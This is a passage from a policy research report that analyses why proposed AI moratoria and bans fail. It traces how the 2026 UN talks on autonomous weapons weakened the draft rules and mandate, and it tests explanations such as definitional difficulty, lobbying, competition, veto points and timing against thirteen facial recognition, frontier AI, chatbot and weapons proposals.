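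The talks then continued with the UN's cameras off and campaigners outside. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, and the group adopted it in the early hours of 5 September.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
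|---|---|---|
| Effects that nobody can anticipate or limit | Using the weapon is illegal | No such prohibition |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Human checks | A person assesses whether the use is legal | No human review of targets that AI identifies |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | No reference |
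| Law that use must comply with | International law, "in particular" the laws of war | The laws of war |

Human Rights Watch says the final report also left out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to the *Post*, the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Brazil's delegate later said that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. But the December version contains none of these words, and Acheson reports that observers had already complained about their absence. Negotiators had presumably put them back during 2026.

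The clause on reviewing targets would have required people to check military targets identified by AI before an attack. One reasonable objection was that the clause could have amounted to a ban, because a weapon is hardly autonomous by the group's own definition if somebody has to approve each target. Drafters could have met that objection by requiring people to approve the type of target and the area instead. The question was practical by then, as the *Post* had already reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help find almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

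A week later, delegates describing the result spoke of "control and human judgment". The new word order may be only stylistic, but "human" now clearly applies only to judgment, the word the United States preferred. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly".

The American and Russian teams each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries sent. A smaller team had fewer people to compare versions, and late at night it could not easily ask its capital for instructions. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

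Any small country could in theory have vetoed a deletion, but a veto is most useful to the countries that mind failure least. A treaty supporter that refused to give up the reference to ethics could have lost the whole report after three years of work. Russia had less to lose because it saw no need for new rules.

Neither Washington nor Moscow responded to the *Post*. Other governments also had reservations. According to a United Nations transcript of the Friday session, Turkey's delegate said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey accepted the word "must" in several paragraphs only on the understanding that it described obligations each country already had.

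The report's definition was clearer than anything the CCW had produced before. In den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, and that the group had declined to adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. The definition covers a weapon if the people planning an attack choose only a category of target and the weapon decides which objects within it to hit. It doesn't apply if they have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation.

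This definition answers the hardest question in the debates before 2021. Under it, a Harpy drone that searches an area for any enemy radar is an autonomous weapon. A ship's Phalanx gun probably is too, even though it is only defensive, because a weapon's purpose no longer matters. The American delegation praised the definition as flexible and clear. The CCW did not negotiate in November, but the lack of an agreed definition was not the reason.

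### Arguments for and against binding rules

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, where governments said how they wanted to proceed. At the meeting, Russia said the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It thought these weapons could reduce the harm war does. It agreed that people should control them, but wanted each state to decide how.

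The United States called the report a "collective success" but said experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies. It suggested several more years of talks, extra sessions, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted governments to voluntarily share information about their own practice. In November it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, according to Jurist.

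The strongest argument for this position is that a treaty is hard to change. If negotiators misjudge a technology that improves every year, they may outlaw a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces. Information about how armies test and supervise their weapons would also be useful immediately, while a treaty might take years to enter into force. However, more sessions and parallel subgroups would favour countries that can send many lawyers. Panama, which doubted the value of repeating the same discussions, proposed cutting them to five days a year unless the group received a mandate to negotiate.

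The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives a reason to think existing law is insufficient. People who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Yet the laws of war require whoever plans an attack to judge whether the target is military and whether the likely civilian deaths would be excessive. A commander can hardly make that judgment without those facts, and existing treaties do not specify how much a commander must know before launching such a weapon. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

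Britain, France and Germany took a middle position. Britain wanted a mandate that could "command broad support" and did not mention a treaty. France said the next mandate could be a mandate to negotiate, but that it would work towards any mandate everyone could accept. Germany wanted work on "a meaningful instrument" and said all sides have to make concessions. The three wanted to keep the main military powers in the talks, which is sensible if a treaty without them would achieve little. But those powers have little reason to compromise if a government announces in advance that it will settle for whatever others accept.

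Brazil, Mexico, Austria, New Zealand and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Brazil said that merely continuing the discussions was "not an acceptable outcome". Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni was to preside over the conference, wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October seven countries, from Austria to Panama, formally proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 instead. His version became the basis for the talks.

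The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day. Russia had used a similar tactic in 2024. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how it agreed to confirm the rules for a meeting only if members restricted observers. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that Israel also resisted binding controls. But by midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

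The wording then changed at least seven times in about 36 hours, by Løvold's account.

| When | Wording | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | One year, compared with the seven countries' plan |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Agreement on the verb and the legal form. Both were now in square brackets, which mark disputed text |
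| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | The priority of new rules, which would follow only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol" | Nothing. It removed a term that nobody could explain |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | The certainty of a protocol |
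| Later still | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The promise that any of it would be binding |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation, and any mention of prohibiting or restricting anything |

The phrase "consider and formulate" came from the expert group's 2023 mandate, so that alternative would have had the experts repeat the task they had just finished. The mix of binding and non-binding provisions was similar to one Switzerland had said in September it could accept. That mix might have been a workable compromise, since a treaty could ban a few weapons and leave training and testing to guidelines.

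The conference's draft final document, as Jurist describes it, matches the last row. It gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and postpones the decision on its legal form until the drafting ends. Thöni also confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The steps in between are less certain because the account of them comes from Løvold, who favours a treaty and was reporting on a closed meeting.

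Accounts also differ on who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States but attributes the last objections to Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. A news report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a ban. Either country could have blocked the text alone, so Russia's refusal may have spared the United States from having to refuse too.

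The majority kept conceding because the expert group's mandate was running out, and without a new one the talks in the CCW would have stopped. Russia probably didn't want that either, since a weak mandate kept the talks in a forum where it has a veto. It had told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive", and a collapse would have encouraged treaty supporters to do that.

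### Progress or failure

Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward". The mandates since 2021 give this some support. The group was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 (United Nations, 2022), formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023, and elaborate "an instrument" in 2026. The verb is the same in 2026 as in 2021, but what the group was asked to produce has become more definite each time. Thöni expected the talks to establish which weapons states can forbid under the laws of war and which they can regulate, so he at least thought the two-part scheme had survived the deletion of "prohibitions and restrictions".

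The ICRC regretted that members had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told AFP it was "disappointing". Critics can point to *The Guardian*'s observation, repeated in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its members adopted a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

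The critics have the stronger case on what the conference had to decide. Members could have extended the old discussions under almost any wording, but the majority had come for a commitment to write binding rules. Any country can now block an instrument in 2028, or agree to one that binds nobody. By this report's categories, the conference weakened the proposed mandate, while the treaty itself remains undecided.

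### Routes around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW lets states start negotiations without consensus. A state can send a written proposal to the UN secretary-general, who asks all members for their views. If a majority of at least 65 agree, the secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference open to every country, as Stop Killer Robots explains. Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW members, so supporters may already have enough votes.

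However, some of those 70 might support negotiations only if Russia and the United States took part. Article 8 also provides that such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention, which they did by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore argue that, although they cannot veto the start of talks under Article 8, they can still veto the adoption of a protocol.

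The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no finished text yet. The elements agreed in September lack many of the provisions they care about, which they could put back in the Assembly.

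Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW restricted landmines without banning them, and dissatisfied governments signed a complete ban in Ottawa a year later. The treaty on cluster munitions followed in 2008. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* suggests that negotiations on autonomous weapons are following the same path.

China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if the countries most capable of building these weapons stayed out. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because competing forums could deepen divisions.

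The landmine treaty is evidence for both sides. It made the weapon so disreputable that the United States, which never joined, used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines. A country in their position would have at least as much reason to avoid a treaty on autonomous weapons, which armies are already using in Ukraine.

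Non-binding agreements have not kept the main powers involved either. In 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Volpi Hiebert, 2026). The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign.

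Volpi Hiebert still thinks middle powers should write a code of conduct and preserve it until the large powers see its value. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* similarly advises them not to worry about how much the United States and China take part. A treaty among willing states could at least stop its members from building or buying the weapons, and it might leave exporters with fewer customers. It would do much less to protect civilians in a war between countries that had not joined.

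## Which explanations fit the record

Definitions, lobbying, competition, veto points and timing could each explain why AI moratoria fail. A veto point is a person or body that can stop a proposal by refusing it. The table lists thirteen proposals for testing these explanations.

| Proposal | Object | Basis of the definition | Main exemptions | Main opponents | Veto points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
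| San Francisco, 2019 | City use of facial recognition | What the software does | District attorney and sheriff, if they certify a need | Police, mildly | Board and mayor | Enacted |
| EU draft white paper, 2020 | Public and private use of facial recognition | What the software does | Security projects, research | Security officials | The Commission | Abandoned |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Use by any public agency | What the software does | Violent felonies, emergencies | Governor, main police union | Two chambers, governor | Weakened |
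| US federal moratorium bill, 2020–2023 | Federal use of facial recognition | What the software does | Whatever Congress later authorised | Unclear, since no committee voted | Committees, two chambers, president | Abandoned |
| Virginia, 2021 | Use by local and campus police | What the software does | State and airport police | Sheriffs | Two chambers, governor | Reversed |
| European Parliament, 2023 | Live identification and most searches of recordings | What the software does, and when | Some serious crimes, for recordings only | Member governments | Parliament, Council | Weakened |
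| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of stronger models | Comparison with GPT-4 | Other AI research | Leading developers | Every leading developer | Abandoned |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 | Its own training and releases | Its own safety levels | None | None outside the company | Anthropic | Reversed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Release of dangerous models | Training computation and cost | Cheaper models | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Two chambers, governor | Abandoned |
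| AB 1064, 2025 | Companion chatbots for children | What the chatbot could do | Chatbots shown to be incapable of foreseeable harm | Technology companies | Two chambers, governor | Abandoned |
| Illinois, 2025 | Offering AI therapy | An existing legal category | Office work, peer support, religious counselling | None in the final votes | Two chambers, governor | Enacted |
| California toys, 2026 | Making and selling chatbot toys | A type of product | Families' own use | Retailers, a group against lawsuits | Two chambers, governor | Enacted |
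| CCW mandate, 2026 | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | What the weapon can do | Unsettled | Russia, the United States | Each of 128 members | Weakened |

Even hand-picked cases can count against an explanation that predicts the wrong outcome, especially when two of them are alike in most other respects.

### Capabilities that are hard to define

A law has to tell people in advance what it forbids. Nobody has found wording that does this for a general ability such as superintelligence without covering harmless systems or missing dangerous ones. If legislators and governors reject bans for that reason, the difficulty of defining the ability explains why the bans fail.

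This explanation fits AB 1064, which Newsom said he vetoed because its restrictions were too broad. It also fits the pause letter, which gave developers no way to tell whether a planned model would be "more powerful than GPT-4".

The difficulty of defining a capability doesn't explain the facial recognition record well. Virginia's legislators banned police use in 2021 and allowed most of it in 2022. They changed what police could do with the software, and a faulty definition wasn't the reason. San Francisco's faulty definition outlawed city employees' phones, but the board fixed the ban and kept it. In California, SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same compute threshold, but Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. The CCW's experts agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in September 2026, but Russia still refused to negotiate in November.

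*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how governments tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities in the early twentieth century. Everyone knew what a submarine or an aeroplane was, but both limits collapsed in wartime because armed forces found them impractical to obey in combat.

Scharre and Lamberth think clarity helps. Soldiers can understand "no gas", whereas "no AI" would be like promising in the 1890s to fight without industrial technology. For weapons that do not exist yet, they recommend rules based on a weapon's intended use, because technical details change.

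Better wording helped to ban blinding lasers. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reports that Sweden proposed a ban when states first drew up the CCW. Other states rejected it, partly for fear of losing the lasers that measure distances and mark targets. In 1995 negotiators found wording that left those lasers legal, and the ban passed. But Watts also thinks armies gave up little, since a blinding laser has no great advantage over other weapons that fire straight at a target. The ban therefore does not show that good wording could overcome strong opposition.

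Drafters can also win over an opponent by defining the banned item to exclude what that opponent wants to keep. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions excludes from its definition weapons that have fewer than ten submunitions and meet four other technical conditions. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Australia made sure that the treaty would not cover its own artillery shells, which release two submunitions each.

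One way to tell whether an objection is about wording is to fix the wording and see whether the objector changes sides. The United States changed sides on lasers, and Anthropic largely did on SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. Russia did not in Geneva either. Definitions may matter more for superintelligence than for anything else in the record, but the test cannot yet be applied there because nobody has offered a definition that answers the objection.

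### Losers who are few and organised

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a law depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. If a ban costs a few companies a great deal and gives millions of people a small benefit, the companies have more reason to organise than the public does. Such a law usually needs what Wilson called an entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who can rouse the public, often after a scandal.

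The narrow bans fit this theory well. In Illinois, the licensed therapists who were likely to benefit were organised, while people who cannot find a therapist were scattered. California's toy ban hurt retailers and toymakers but not the technology companies that had fought AB 1064. Between its 2020 moratorium and its 2021 proposal, the European Commission also stopped trying to restrict private companies' use of facial recognition, which gave businesses less reason to resist.

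Virginia is harder to explain by police lobbying. Its police were presumably as well organised when they lost in 2021 as when they won in 2022. The ban may have led them to lobby harder, but the 2021 elections had also changed who held office.

Organised companies have also lost on chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that fourteen states had enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar that year. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in six of those states, and Republicans in eight. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. Wilson's theory allows for this, since an entrepreneur can use reports of harm to children to win support. But because the theory can explain both the companies' defeats and their victories, it predicts little unless somebody can say beforehand which scandals will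 be big enough.

The theory also depends on agreement about who gains. Supporters of police facial recognition think that it benefits the public by helping police solve crimes, and that it mainly harms the few people it wrongly matches. If they are right, the losers are few but badly organised. Someone arrested by mistake in Detroit has no easy way to find others in the same position, so groups such as the ACLU have to campaign for them.

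### Rivals who keep building

Some abilities are valuable mainly because others lack them. A country or company that stops developing such an ability falls behind any rival that continues, and may be unable to check whether its rivals have stopped too.

Competition explains a good deal about frontier AI and weapons. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge, and Pakistan said it would need autonomous weapons to counter India's. Competition explains very little about the other cases, because Virginia's police do not compete with Maryland's and no country will gain an advantage over the United States by selling more talking toys.

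Some historical evidence supports this. From the early 1600s, Japan's rulers restricted guns for about 250 years without formally outlawing them. They moved the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salaries and ordered hardly any guns. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with cannon that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal guns fired shot of six to eight pounds. Scharre and Lamberth report that a new government was soon rapidly modernising the army.

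*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers and finds that a country that stops alone exposes itself, but both gain if both stop. The agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. If a country with a two-year lead pauses alone, its rival needs more than two years to catch up, because the rival has less left to copy as the gap closes.

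The paper examines a plan from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI capabilities at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume development in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. A plan like this might still look unfair to whichever country was behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

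None of the frontier AI proposals in the table would have bound every rival, so they cannot show whether developers would accept a limit that bound all of them. Autonomous weapons are better evidence, because a treaty would have bound every state that joined. Russia and the United States both resisted one. They may have doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or wanted the weapons more than they feared facing them.

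Governments have held back from developing technologies even when rivals might not. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that states delayed or gave up, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Some of these looked too expensive or unlikely to work. Maas thinks concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was decisive in a few cases.

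Maas does not expect AI to be easy to restrain. States found it easier to drop a project that took many years, earned nothing along the way and belonged to a single institution. But AI companies can sell each new model, and many are building the technology at once.

### A single veto

The more parties that can block a proposal, the more likely one of them will. Russia reportedly used the CCW's consensus rule to block a mandate to negotiate, and Newsom vetoed two California bills that both chambers had passed.

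Yet counting veto points often predicts the wrong outcome. Countries banned blinding lasers under the same consensus rule that Russia used in 2026. Virginia's ban and the law that undid it both needed the approval of two chambers and a governor. Illinois has as many veto points as California, but nobody there used one to stop the therapy ban.

The EU's record does not fit the theory that moratoria fail because many institutions must agree. The Commission dropped its 2020 moratorium without waiting for Parliament or the governments to object, whereas a narrower ban later passed all three institutions. How much a ban takes away, and from whom, seems to matter more here.

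Veto points are better at explaining how far a text gets cut once someone objects. When Massachusetts lawmakers lacked the votes to override their governor, they rewrote the rule to suit him. In Geneva, the wording moved towards what Russia would accept.

They also protect a ban after it becomes law, unless it has a sunset clause, as California's body-camera ban did. Oregon had passed a similar ban in 2017 (Laperruque, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, 2025), and New Hampshire followed (Reason Foundation, *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition*).

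An early limit on bombing from the air also had an end date. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. They renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had all joined the original, did not ratify the renewal, according to Watts. The renewed ban did little to restrain bombing in later wars.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it and it is hard to change.

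The EU's two rules on facial recognition fit the second half of this dilemma. Parliament's ban on live identification largely survived the 2023 negotiations, but its ban on searching recordings did not. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, reports that police in 16 member states were already searching recordings, and that four more were likely to start. Austrian police had used such software 581 times and identified 83 suspects. Governments were therefore defending a working tool when they opposed the ban on searching recordings, whereas live identification was mostly a future one. This comparison is cleaner than most because the same Parliament, governments and negotiators decided both questions in a single deal.

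San Francisco and Boston also acted when their police had little to give up. But Virginia passed its ban by an overwhelming majority in 2021, even though Norfolk's detectives had already been using facial recognition. That existing use may help explain why the ban lasted only a year.

The first half of the dilemma, acting too early, is harder to test. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) studied 91 abandoned AI systems from a database of AI incidents and found that organisations had dropped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. This suggests people usually act once they can see a problem, but such a database will miss most projects that organisations cancelled at the proposal stage. The researchers also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 cases in which developers had abandoned a system.

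Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, finds that states accept limits on a weapon more readily before it is in wide use, as they did with blinding lasers. But a government may refuse to give up a weapon whose value it cannot yet judge. Watts predicted for this reason that states were unlikely to agree on specific rules for autonomous weapons in the near future, and ten years later they still had not.

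Opponents called a treaty on autonomous weapons premature in 2017. By 2026 armies were using the weapons in Ukraine, and it was arguably too late for a treaty. The campaign's results were much the same at both times, so either the right moment passed very quickly or timing was never the main obstacle.

Wide use does not rule out a ban either. Armies had long used landmines and cluster munitions when most countries banned them, and Watts concludes that campaigners against such weapons need patience. In both cases, campaigners had decades of evidence about injured civilians. The EU's ban on sexual image tools took only months, because the harm was obvious and few legitimate businesses depended on the tools.

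Waiting might do more harm in frontier AI. *The Closing Window* describes a control system that would require large groups of AI chips to be in monitored data centres. Companies could go on running existing models freely, because none is catastrophically dangerous. If somebody built a model that was, inspectors would also have to watch any small group of chips able to run it. A government that waited for proof of catastrophic danger would need a far more intrusive system than one that acted earlier.

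### The low odds for any bill in Congress

Congress completed 2,539 of the 113,248 measures its members introduced between 2009 and 2024, or 2.2%, based on figures in LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. The rate was 1.4% in the last of those eight Congresses.

At least six of the federal proposals in this record would have halted an AI technology or something needed to build it. They are the three versions of the facial recognition moratorium, the bill against its use by immigration officers, the data-centre moratorium and the superintelligence ban. None has become law. If each had the same chance as an average bill, the chance of that result would be:

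> (1 − 0.0224)^6 ≈ 0.87

Six failures are therefore what we should expect even if Congress had nothing against moratoria. Under that assumption, the chance of every bill failing would drop below one in twenty only after about 130 bills. This calculation treats the bills as independent, but three of them are versions of the same bill, so the evidence is even weaker.

The average understates how often ideas become law. Congress packs many proposals into large bills that each count once, and the total includes resolutions that nobody intended to become law. Rogers (2025) counts more measures as passed and gets 3.3% for the Congress of 2023 and 2024. That Congress also passed the fewest laws since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). But even if each of the six bills had a one in ten chance of becoming law, all six would fail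 more than half the time.

Milder bills on the same subjects fail too. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a bill requiring airport security officers to tell passengers they could refuse a face scan had stalled like many before it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed only one enacted law by August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act prohibits a use rather than a capability, by making it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

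The base rate is less helpful outside Congress because passage rates vary widely by state. Texas enacted more than a quarter of the 41 AI bills it considered in five common areas in 2025, while New York passed relatively few of 76, according to AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later*. The base rate also cannot explain why SB 1047 and AB 1064 failed, since each had already passed both chambers. Even in Congress, a low average does not explain why any particular bill failed, though it does mean that six failures can be explained without a special theory about moratoria.

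Scharre and Lamberth call international arms control the exception rather than the rule, but they also summarise 44 historical attempts to restrict weapons. Of the 41 with known outcomes, six failed outright, another six were short-lived or later collapsed, and the other 29 had at least some success. Most of these attempts had already produced a rule, so the figures are little help in judging proposals that never got that far. They do suggest that reaching an agreement is often harder than keeping it.

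Maas adds that people underestimate restraint because they remember only the weapons that states built. Even a mistaken belief in a ban can hold back a technology. For centuries, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

### The ban as an opening bid

Campaigners may ask for a ban as a first offer when their goal is regulation. On this view, a weakened moratorium should count as a successful negotiation.

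For some moratoria this is true by design. *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States* (Spivack and Garvie, 2020) distinguishes "time-bound" moratoria, which end on a set date, from "directive" ones, which last until a legislature acts. A directive moratorium is meant to be replaced by a law, and a time-bound one can have the same purpose. In 2013, Virginia halted government use of drones for two years so that lawmakers could write rules with the police and others. Its 2021 law on facial recognition resembled a directive moratorium, though the law that replaced it restored most police uses.

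Moratoria could look more or less successful depending on how a researcher classifies laws like California's body-camera law. Spivack and Garvie classify it as narrow regulation, and Reason Foundation calls it a moratorium. Policing Project's *The Growing World of Face Recognition Legislation* has a separate category for partial bans, which might suit the law better.

Many of the failures look better when compared with the earlier law. Massachusetts, the EU and California all ended up with stricter rules. Washington State's 2019 moratorium failed, but the state's legislators passed a law regulating facial recognition in 2020. Laperruque counts 15 states that limited police use of the technology by the end of 2024. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 13 states and 23 localities with laws on the technology, presumably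 because it classifies some laws differently.

Even a failed proposal may change what people are willing to consider. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews research on the early nuclear age and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed, but several researchers argue that radical proposals like it widened the range of options and that a new technology can briefly make such ideas politically possible. The pause letter may have done something similar for AI, since the leaders of several companies endorsed a slowdown three years later.

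None of this shows that asking for a ban produced the regulation. Lawmakers might have passed the same rules, or better ones, if nobody had mentioned a ban. The regulation also counts as a good bargain only if the ban's supporters wanted it. The people who drafted San Francisco's ban objected even to accurate facial recognition, so for them regulation would have been a defeat.

Bargaining can also leave campaigners with nothing. In California, civil liberties groups got neither a lasting ban on facial recognition in police body cameras nor rules on how police use the technology. Campaigners willing to settle for regulation have to accept it while it is still on offer.

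Opponents of a ban also do not always accept something weaker. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* argues that the United States, China and Russia would be more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban, citing a 1996 protocol on landmines. By 2026 most supporters of a treaty had accepted a mixture of prohibitions and rules, but Russia and the United States still resisted it.

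A compromise may also hold less well than a ban. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans on a weapon have usually outlasted rules that allow it in some circumstances, because armies at war stretch the exceptions. They rate the CCW's original 1980 rules on using landmines as unsuccessful and the 1997 ban as generally successful. This may apply less to police, who answer to courts in peacetime. But officers in New Orleans bypassed the city's compromise ordinance by using live alerts from a private network.
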